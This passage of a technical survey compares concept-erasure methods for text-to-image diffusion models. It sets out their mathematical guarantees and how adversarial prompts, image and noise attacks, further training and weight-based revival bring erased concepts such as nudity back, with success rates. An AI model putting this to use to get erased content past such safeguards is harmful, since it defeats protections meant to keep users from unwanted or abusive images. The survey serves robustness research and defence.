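Replay explains the 0.99% figure, but the two fresh tests also disagree. ConceptPrune's 64.8% for nudity happens to be close to Li and colleagues' 61.3%, but its average over the same six concepts was only 27% in the original paper. Li and colleagues' screened prompts and their top-ten rule for Van Gogh both make an attack easier, which raises the figures for every method, and ConceptPrune's the most. ConceptPrune was twice as resistant as ESD in the original paper but slightly less resistant than ESD in the re-test. It was more resistant than UCE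 in both.

The studies agree much better on the attacks that don't need the model's weights. Chavhan and colleagues reported an 85.2% reduction on the Ring-A-Bell list, so 14.8% of the nude images remained. Sun, Zhong and colleagues measured between 14.1% and 22.5% on three versions of the list, and Li and colleagues measured 18.1% over six concepts. For MMA, the original paper implies that 4.4% remained, and Sun, Zhong and colleagues measured 3.3%.

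Even results on replayed lists of adversarial prompts are not fully comparable between papers. According to *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024), some earlier papers used versions of the Ring-A-Bell and P4D lists that differ from the originals, which were not yet public at the time.

### Prompts that work on one model and not another

A third re-test, in *Concept Acupuncturist*, ranks ConceptPrune as the most robust of five methods on SDXL-Turbo. UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts succeeded against it in 8.3% of cases on average, compared with 17.9% for UCE and 31.3% for ESD. For nudity, the average success rate across I2P, MMA and UnlearnDiffAtk prompts was 2.8%, compared with 25.5% for UCE. The researchers attribute this robustness to ConceptPrune setting weights directly to zero.

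They also note that such prompts transfer poorly between generators, and their own figures measure the extent. The table compares how often the concept appeared with UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts and with ordinary prompts, using four denoising steps each time.

| Concept | Unmodified model, ordinary prompts | Unmodified model, adversarial prompts | ConceptPrune, ordinary prompts | ConceptPrune, adversarial prompts |
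|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 88.4% | 36.6% | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Van Gogh | 92.3% | 14.1% | 33.9% | 3.5% |
| Church | 99.2% | 44.3% | 78.4% | 15.9% |
| Parachute | 98.0% | 29.2% | 78.8% | 12.5% |

Plain requests for a church produce one in 78.4% of the pruned model's images, but the adversarial prompts produce one in only 15.9%. The adversarial prompts made the concept rarer even in the unmodified model. The two sets of prompts come from different benchmarks, so the columns are not strictly comparable, but differences this large can't come from a successful attack. The ranking therefore provides very little evidence about whether ConceptPrune resists a determined attacker on SDXL-Turbo.

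### Images and starting noise

If pruning works regardless of how a prompt is worded, its advantage over projection editing should be greatest against attacks that leave the wording unchanged. Li and colleagues tested this with RECALL, which changes an image input, and with their own attack, IVO, which changes the starting noise. The table shows attack success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over their six concepts.

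| Method | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECALL (image) | IVO (noise) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 23.3% | 17.1% | 89.5% | 90.8% | 86.5% | 61.4% |
| ESD | 18.5% | 6.9% | 58.1% | 85.6% | 94.2% | 52.7% |
| ConceptPrune | 18.1% | 6.5% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 69.0% | 45.7% |
| SalUn | 11.3% | 4.6% | 55.6% | 71.0% | 65.0% | 41.5% |
| RECE | 4.8% | 11.5% | 55.9% | 66.5% | 61.3% | 40.0% |
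| AdvUnlearn | 1.7% | 3.3% | 25.7% | 62.1% | 57.5% | 30.1% |
| STEREO | 2.9% | 2.9% | 24.8% | 50.2% | 59.6% | 28.1% |
| CeFlune | 0.0% | 3.3% | 26.6% | 45.0% | 43.5% | 23.7% |

ConceptPrune does better than UCE on all five attacks, leading by about 17 points on both the image and starting-noise attacks. But RECE, which edits projections like UCE, does better than ConceptPrune on four of the five, including those two. The type of edit alone therefore doesn't determine how robust a method is. However, RECE badly damaged the model when it erased the tench, lowering the CLIP score on COCO captions from 25.8 to 17.6.

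Apart from CeFlune, the most robust methods are AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which train against attacks but take much longer. Li and colleagues timed the erasure of parachutes at 23 minutes for ConceptPrune, 34 minutes for RECE, 36 minutes for CeFlune, 2.7 hours for STEREO and 53 hours for AdvUnlearn. CeFlune comes from the same team as the IVO attack and was designed in response to weaknesses that IVO exposed, so its lead on that attack is less informative than the other methods' results.

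The averages make every method look more robust than it is because P4D barely worked in this test. The images it produced had CLIP scores of only 8 to 13 against the original prompts, so they had little to do with the request. P4D succeeded against ConceptPrune in 6.5% of cases, while plain prompts had brought the concept back in 11.8%. Yang and colleagues, however, had found P4D about as effective as UnlearnDiffAtk. Without P4D, ConceptPrune's average rises to 55.5% and UCE's to 72.5%.

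An average is also a questionable summary because an attacker will use whichever attack works best. Li and colleagues themselves define attack resistance as the success rate of the strongest attack, which is 90.8% against UCE, 73.5% against ConceptPrune, 66.5% against RECE and 59.6% against STEREO.

To test the starting-noise attack, Li and colleagues generated 30 images for each prompt and counted the attack as successful if the detector found the concept in any of them. Even ordinary noise would often succeed under this rule. ConceptPrune left a church in 24% of images from plain prompts, so the chance of at least one church among 30 independent images is 1 − 0.76³⁰, or more than 99.9%. Averaged over all six concepts, the same calculation gives 67%, close to the 69.0% that IVO achieved.

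Some prompts leak much more than others, so the images are not independent and plain repetition would succeed less often than 67%. Li and colleagues also found that replacing noise derived from real pictures of the concept with random noise lowered the success rate against ESD from 95.4% to 60.8%. Some of the attack's success therefore comes from information in the noise, although the resulting images don't simply copy the pictures. IVO's images also matched their prompts best of all five attacks, with a CLIP score of 30.4 for ConceptPrune, so the attack was not just fooling the detector.

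Repetition matters beyond this one attack. An erasure rate of 90% describes a single image, and most users can generate several, which raises the chance that the erased concept appears in at least one.

Li and colleagues also tested zeroing the weights of the layers that CeFlune selects for each concept. The IVO attack succeeded in 88.3% of cases after zeroing, compared with 43.5% when they fine-tuned the same layers instead. An adversarial prompt can't reactivate zeroed weights, but the rest of the network can still produce the concept. Fine-tuning can make the selected layers counteract the concept, whereas zeroing only removes their contribution.

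*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) reports a similar pattern for methods that train against adversarial text. After these methods erased the golf ball from Stable Diffusion 1.5, they blocked adversarial prompts, but the golf ball's visual features were still there when the researchers bypassed the text. Blocking a concept's wording doesn't necessarily remove the model's ability to draw it, and ConceptPrune does both only partially.

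### How ConceptPrune fares against each kind of attacker

ConceptPrune usually holds up against someone who copies published adversarial prompts into a website. The main studies agree that about 3% to 4% of the nude images remain on the MMA list and 14% to 23% on the Ring-A-Bell lists. UCE leaves more than twice as many on Ring-A-Bell. Against copied prompts, ConceptPrune is nearly as good as methods that take hours of training.

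The risk from a website user who refines prompts by trial and error is harder to assess. Fixed prompts are a weaker attack than trial and error, and the white-box tests assume access that the user lacks, so the user's success rate probably lies between the rates in those two kinds of test. If a company prunes a public generator with the published code and settings, hiding the weights gives less protection than it seems to, because an outsider can build nearly the same model.

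Image uploads add a risk that has little to do with the wording of prompts. RECALL's 73.5% figure depends on access to the weights, so it overstates what an ordinary user could do with an uploaded picture. The risk is still a reason for a company to check uploads and finished images separately, whichever concepts it has pruned.

An attacker who has downloaded the pruned model can run every attack in the table as often as necessary. For nudity, the best-supported estimate is that a fresh search over words succeeds about two times in three. The success rate for styles and objects is less certain, since the original paper reports rates from 0% to 34% and the re-test's average is 61.3%. Changing the image or the starting noise succeeds about 70% of the time. The attacker can also retrain the model to bring the concept back. STEREO and AdvUnlearn resist a search over words much better, but they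 still fail in at least half of cases when the attacker changes the image or the noise.

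## What does pruning guarantee, compared with editing a projection?

Pruning guarantees that particular weights contribute nothing, whatever the prompt. Editing a projection with UCE instead gives a guarantee about a list of text embeddings, the vectors that the text encoder computes for particular phrases. Both guarantees concern the arithmetic inside one layer, so neither ensures that the model can no longer draw the target concept, which has to be tested by experiment.

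### The UCE formula

UCE edits only the key and value matrices of cross-attention, W_K and W_V. The user supplies two lists. The first, E, pairs each target embedding c with the embedding c* that should take its place. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace the name of the illustrator Kelly McKernan with "art", for example, and nudity with an empty prompt. The second list, P, holds embeddings whose outputs should stay the same. For each matrix W_old, UCE looks for the new matrix W that minimises

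Σ_E ‖W·c − W_old·c*‖² + Σ_P ‖W·p − W_old·p‖²

The first sum measures how far each target's output still is from its replacement's output. The second measures how much the outputs of the preserved embeddings p have changed. This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the answer directly:

W = (Σ_E W_old·c*·cᵀ + Σ_P W_old·p·pᵀ) · (Σ_E c·cᵀ + Σ_P p·pᵀ)⁻¹

The user doesn't have to generate any images. But the inverse in the formula exists only if the listed embeddings together cover all 768 dimensions of the text embedding. A list with one phrase covers one dimension, and Gandikota and colleagues erased the ImageNette objects this way, with nothing on the preserve list. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *SPEED* that in practice UCE adds a small multiple of the identity matrix, λI, before inverting. This term penalises every change to W, so even a listed target doesn't quite reach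 its replacement.

The formula becomes much simpler for one target embedding c of length 1 and an empty preserve list. For any embedding u, the new output is

W·u = W_old·u + (c·u)/(1 + λ) · (W_old·c* − W_old·c)

The product c·u is the overlap between u and the target. The target's overlap with itself is 1, so with λ = 0.1 its output moves 91% of the way to the replacement. The output for a phrase with an overlap of 0.6 moves 55% of the way, and the output for a phrase with no overlap doesn't move. The user can't control what happens to unlisted wording, which depends only on how the text encoder arranges its vectors.

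A two-dimensional example shows the difference. If the rows of W_old are (2, 2) and (1, 1), the replacement's output is zero, and λ is negligible, the edit changes the rows to (0, 2) and (0, 1).

| Wording | Embedding | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listed name | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| An unlisted phrase that overlaps with it | (0.6, 0.8) | (2.8, 1.4) | (1.6, 0.8) |
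| An unlisted synonym at right angles to it | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

Before the edit, the projection produced the same output for the name and the synonym. Afterwards it produces nothing for the name, but its output for the synonym is unchanged, even though the edit has met its objective perfectly. Real synonyms are seldom exactly at right angles to the name, so they usually lose part of their effect.

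CLIP's text encoder computes each token's vector from that token and the ones before it, so even the concept's own name has different vectors in different prompts. "Gogh" has one vector in "Van Gogh" and another in "a cat in the style of Van Gogh". The tokens after the name can also carry information about it. UCE's guarantee covers the vectors on the list, and its effect on any other prompt depends on how much that prompt's vectors overlap with them.

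The guarantee also extends only to the layer's output. Besides keys and values, the denoiser uses image features that come from the starting noise and earlier steps. This helps explain why attacks that change the noise or a starting image, without changing the prompt, succeed against UCE almost nine times in ten.

### Guarantees about the concepts to keep

In a small example, the preserve list greatly reduces the edit's effect on a kept concept. Suppose the target embedding is (0.6, 0.8), the concept to keep is (1, 0), and λ is 0.1. Without a preserve list, the kept concept's output moves 55% of the way towards the replacement. With the kept concept on the list, its output moves only 7%, and the target's output still moves 87%.

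The remaining 7% is typical of UCE, which balances two goals and usually meets neither exactly. Li, Wang and colleagues offer a proof that its error on the kept concepts is always above zero. This is slightly too strong, because the formula does not affect a kept embedding that is at right angles to the target and to everything else on the lists. But embeddings of related concepts overlap, so in practice some error remains, and it accumulates as the list of targets grows.

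Gandikota and colleagues tested this with 1,000 artists, erasing some and preserving the rest. The CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 31.3 for the unmodified model to 30.1 after they erased 100 artists and 21.1 after 500. The FID rose from 14.5 to 72.4 over the same range. They suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities.

An edit also can't keep the outputs for a long preserve list exactly unchanged, because a text embedding has only 768 dimensions. Once the preserved embeddings span all of them, the only matrix that leaves every preserved output unchanged is the original one, so no edit is possible.

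SPEED makes the preservation exact by restricting the edit to the dimensions that the kept concepts don't use. It works as follows:

1. Stack the embeddings of the kept concepts into a matrix C₀.
2. Find the null space of C₀, meaning all the directions at right angles to every kept embedding.
3. Build the projection P that keeps only the part of a vector in those directions.
4. Solve for a correction Δ that sends the targets to their replacements, and use W = W_old + Δ·P.

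P sends every kept embedding to zero, so Δ·P·C₀ = 0 and the kept outputs don't change. If the kept concept is (1, 0), P removes the first coordinate of every embedding, so the target (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8) and the edit acts only on that remainder. The edit can still change the target's output by the full amount, but the correction must be 1.25 times as large, and any unlisted concept that lies in the second direction receives the enlarged change. The more a target resembles the kept concepts, the larger this side effect becomes.

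Each kept concept also leaves less room for editing. Li, Wang and colleagues use lists of 1,352 fictional characters and 1,734 artists, both longer than 768. They therefore drop the concepts that the edit would affect less than average, and treat directions that the kept concepts barely use as unused. The dropped concepts have no guarantee, and the second step makes the guarantee approximate for the rest. An exact guarantee is therefore possible only for a fairly short list.

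### Rotating the matrix

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, multiply the matrix instead of adding to it:

W = Q·W_old, with QᵀQ = I

Q is an orthogonal matrix, which turns vectors without stretching them. A standard formula finds the Q that brings the targets closest to their replacements while changing the kept outputs as little as possible. The edit is guaranteed to preserve exactly the lengths of the projection matrix's columns and the angles between them, but its outputs for the kept concepts are only a best fit, as with UCE.

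The researchers protect the geometry because of an experiment with the word "cat". Halving all the key and value weights hardly changed the picture, rotating all the columns together changed what it showed, and rotating each column separately ruined it. Example pictures for one word are weak evidence for a general rule about how these matrices store concepts.

Q preserves the length of every output, so the edit can change the direction of a concept's output but can never reduce it to zero. Q also acts on the output rather than the text embedding. In the two-dimensional case above, the name and the synonym both produced (2, 1), so a rotation would turn both in the same way. It would therefore also change the output of a synonym that UCE misses, as long as the name and the synonym produce similar outputs. For the same reason, it would turn a kept concept whose output resembles the target's.

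Sun, Yu and colleagues ran their own tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing five everyday classes such as airplanes and cats, one at a time, and then 100 celebrities at once. The table shows how often a classifier still recognised the erased concepts and those meant to be kept.

| Method | One class erased: target | One class erased: other classes | 100 celebrities erased: targets | 100 celebrities erased: other celebrities |
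|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 98.1% | 98.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| UCE | 14.0% | 98.5% | 58.7% | 76.8% |
| SPEED | 21.8% | 98.5% | 5.2% | 92.7% |
| Orthogonal Concept Erasure | 4.6% | 98.7% | 3.4% | 94.4% |

SPEED's stronger guarantee made no measurable difference with a single target, probably because the other classes have little in common with it. It mattered a lot for the celebrities, who are numerous and resemble each other. The guarantee covers only the kept concepts, not how completely the target is removed, and SPEED removed single targets less thoroughly than UCE did. With SPEED, the classifier still found the airplane in 57.8% of images.

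### Projection at run time

AdaVD, the run-time method that filters cross-attention values, leaves the weights alone. It records the value vector t of the target and subtracts the part of each new value v that points the same way. CARE, which Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, built on it, subtracts along a different direction d:

v′ = v − g · (d·v)/(d·d) · d

The gate g opens when v resembles t. In the strict version of the method, d is t minus its component in the kept subspace, which is the set of all linear combinations of the values of a few chosen concepts. Every value v in that subspace is at right angles to d, so d·v is exactly zero and the formula is guaranteed to subtract nothing, even when the gate is fully open.

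Upman and colleagues run a softer version in their experiments, which weakens the directions shared with the kept concepts but doesn't remove them:

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹·t

The M rows of B are the values of the kept concepts, usually six, and γ sets how soft the protection is. Suppose t is (2, 5), the only kept value is (1, 0), and the gate is fully open. AdaVD changes the kept value to (0.86, −0.34). The soft version with γ = 0.5 changes it to (0.98, −0.13), and the strict version leaves it at (1, 0).

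The softer choice makes sense because protecting more of the concepts close to the target also preserves more of the target. When the researchers erased the actor Bruce Lee with γ = 0.05, the CLIP score for prompts naming him was 30.0, close to the unmodified model's 30.8, so the model still generated him. At γ = 0.2 the score fell to 17.2. Choosing kept concepts that were too similar to him also weakened the erasure, with a score of 22.9.

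The gate makes the edit depend on wording because it compares v with the recorded value of the target's name. If another phrase produces the same picture through a different value, the gate stays mostly closed.

### What follows from a zero

A weight that ConceptPrune has set to zero contributes nothing, whatever the prompt, starting noise or denoising step. An attacker who controls only the inputs cannot change that, so in this respect the guarantee is stronger than UCE's.

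But it is a guarantee about a weight and not about a concept. Suppose one output feature depends on two neurons:

y = 0.9·h₁ + 0.4·h₂

For an ordinary parachute prompt, both neurons have an activation of 1, so y = 1.3. Pruning the first weight cuts y to 0.4. An input that drives the second neuron to 3.25 brings y back to 0.4 · 3.25 = 1.3, so the rest of the network receives the same signal as before pruning.

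No theorem rules out an input that brings the erased concept back after pruning. At the finest resolution, each row of W2 loses about 25 of its 1,280 weights, so the pruned matrix almost certainly keeps its full rank of 320. If it does, then for any output the intact layer could produce, some combination of activations would make the pruned layer produce it too. Not every combination can occur, because the activations come from image features computed by earlier layers. Only experiments can show how often the combinations that restore a concept do occur, and a fresh search for adversarial wording brought nudity back about two times in three.

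The same example shows that pruning does not guarantee that other concepts are preserved. For a prompt about a park, let h₁ be 0.7 and h₂ be 1, so y = 1.03. ConceptPrune selects the first weight because its neuron is more active for the parachute than for the park. After pruning, y is 0.4 for both prompts, a drop of 0.63 for the park. UCE's objective at least penalizes changes to the listed concepts, whereas ConceptPrune has no such term.

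*Empty SPACE* (2026) combines the two approaches. It applies a UCE-style update repeatedly and ends with a sparse cross-attention matrix, in which many entries are zero. Like pruned weights, these entries stay zero whatever the prompt. But the objective covers only the listed embeddings, so the method gives no guarantee for the remaining weights when a prompt uses new wording.

### Time and number of weights

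Li and colleagues measured the side effects of erasing the concept of a parachute from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table includes RECE, which extends UCE, as a second projection-editing method.

| Method | Time | Graphics memory | Weights involved | Erasure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 1.4 seconds | 5.3 GB | 19.17 million | 70.5% |
| RECE | 34 minutes | 5.8 GB | 19.17 million | 97.5% |
| ConceptPrune | 23 minutes | 9.3 GB | 0.99 million | 93.5% |

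UCE is about 1,000 times faster than ConceptPrune because it needs only text embeddings and some matrix algebra. The difference hardly matters for a single concept, which takes ConceptPrune about 23 minutes, but 100 artists would take it about 38 hours. Li, Wang and colleagues report five seconds for 100 concepts with SPEED. Sun, Yu and colleagues report 4.3 seconds, and point out that SPEED's figure excludes the time needed to prepare the list of kept concepts.

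UCE is fast, but parachutes remained in almost 30% of its images in this test. RECE avoids this problem but takes longer than pruning.

The weight counts are less comparable than they look. The 19.17 million for UCE includes every weight in the 32 key and value matrices it edits. But for one target embedding, the change to each matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row, so about 50,000 numbers can describe the change to all 32. The 0.99 million for ConceptPrune is exactly 2% of the weights in the matrices it prunes, so it probably comes from the setting k = 2% rather than a count of the merged mask.

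### Is it safe to distribute a pruned model?

The argument for changing the weights is strongest when a developer wants to publish the model, because users can leave out run-time methods such as AdaVD and CARE as easily as they can remove a filter. ConceptPrune looks ideal for this case because it prunes weights.

Zeroing weights gives weaker protection than it seems to. In *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used only the released weights of pruned models to make them generate erased objects again, raising a classifier's average accuracy on those objects from 8% to 54%.

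Their defence is to fill the pruned positions with small random values instead of zeros. Over twelve object classes, this left the erasure about as strong as before, with 7% to 10% accuracy on the erased objects for all but the largest values they tried. When they tried the revival again on the defended models, accuracy reached only 6% to 11%. The random values have to be small because large ones damaged the rest of the model as well.

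The defence takes little compute and needs no training, so there is little reason to publish a pruned model without it. But it has been tested against only one method of revival, and nobody has shown that it would stop a different one. It also gives up pruning's one exact guarantee, that a pruned weight contributes nothing however large the activation. If a random value of 0.01 replaces the weight of 0.9 in the example above, the first neuron contributes 0.01 to y instead of nothing. That is harmless for ordinary activations, but the contribution now grows with the activation.

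Further training is a broader problem because it affects every kind of erased model. Li and colleagues found that after a short round of extra training on Van Gogh images, models erased with UCE, ConceptPrune and two fine-tuning methods produced his style again in most of their images. Their own method, CeFlune, erased the style in 99% of images before the extra training and in none after it. AdvUnlearn held up best, going from 92% to 72.5%. The pruned weights stayed at zero throughout, so the guarantee about them still held even though the style returned.

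A user may also bring back an erased concept unintentionally. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that an erased concept can reappear after further training on unrelated data. Many people adapt open models to their own pictures, so a developer can't assume that the concept will stay erased. Li and colleagues also see an advantage in being able to reverse the erasure, since a developer may want to restore a concept when requirements change.

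Whether an edited version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5 is safe to distribute has limited practical importance, because anyone who wants the erased concept can download the original model. Erasure in the weights matters more when a developer publishes only the edited version. It can then keep casual users from generating the concept and prevent accidental images of it, but it can't stop someone who is willing to modify the model.

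The table sets out what follows from each method's design and what it costs.

| Method | Target concept | Other concepts | Dependence on wording | Permanence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Best fit for listed embeddings | Best fit for listed embeddings | High; unlisted wording changes only as far as it overlaps with the list | In the weights; further training can undo it | 1.4 seconds for one concept |
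| SPEED | Best fit in the directions that kept concepts leave free | Exact for a short list, approximate for a long one | High | In the weights | 5 seconds for 100 concepts |
| Orthogonal Concept Erasure | Best fit; the output turns but can't vanish | Best fit for listed concepts; exact for the geometry of the matrix | Lower if unlisted wording produces the same output as the target | In the weights | 4.3 seconds for 100 concepts |
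| CARE | Removal of one direction when a value resembles the target's | Exact in the strict version, approximate in the version tested | Moderate; depends on the gate | Run-time code that users can leave out | 1.2 seconds to set up, 0.7% more time per image |
| ConceptPrune | None for the concept; zeroed weights contribute nothing | None | None for the zeroed weights, but the mask comes from a few ordinary prompts | In the weights; further training can undo it, and plain zeros allow revival | 23 minutes for one concept |
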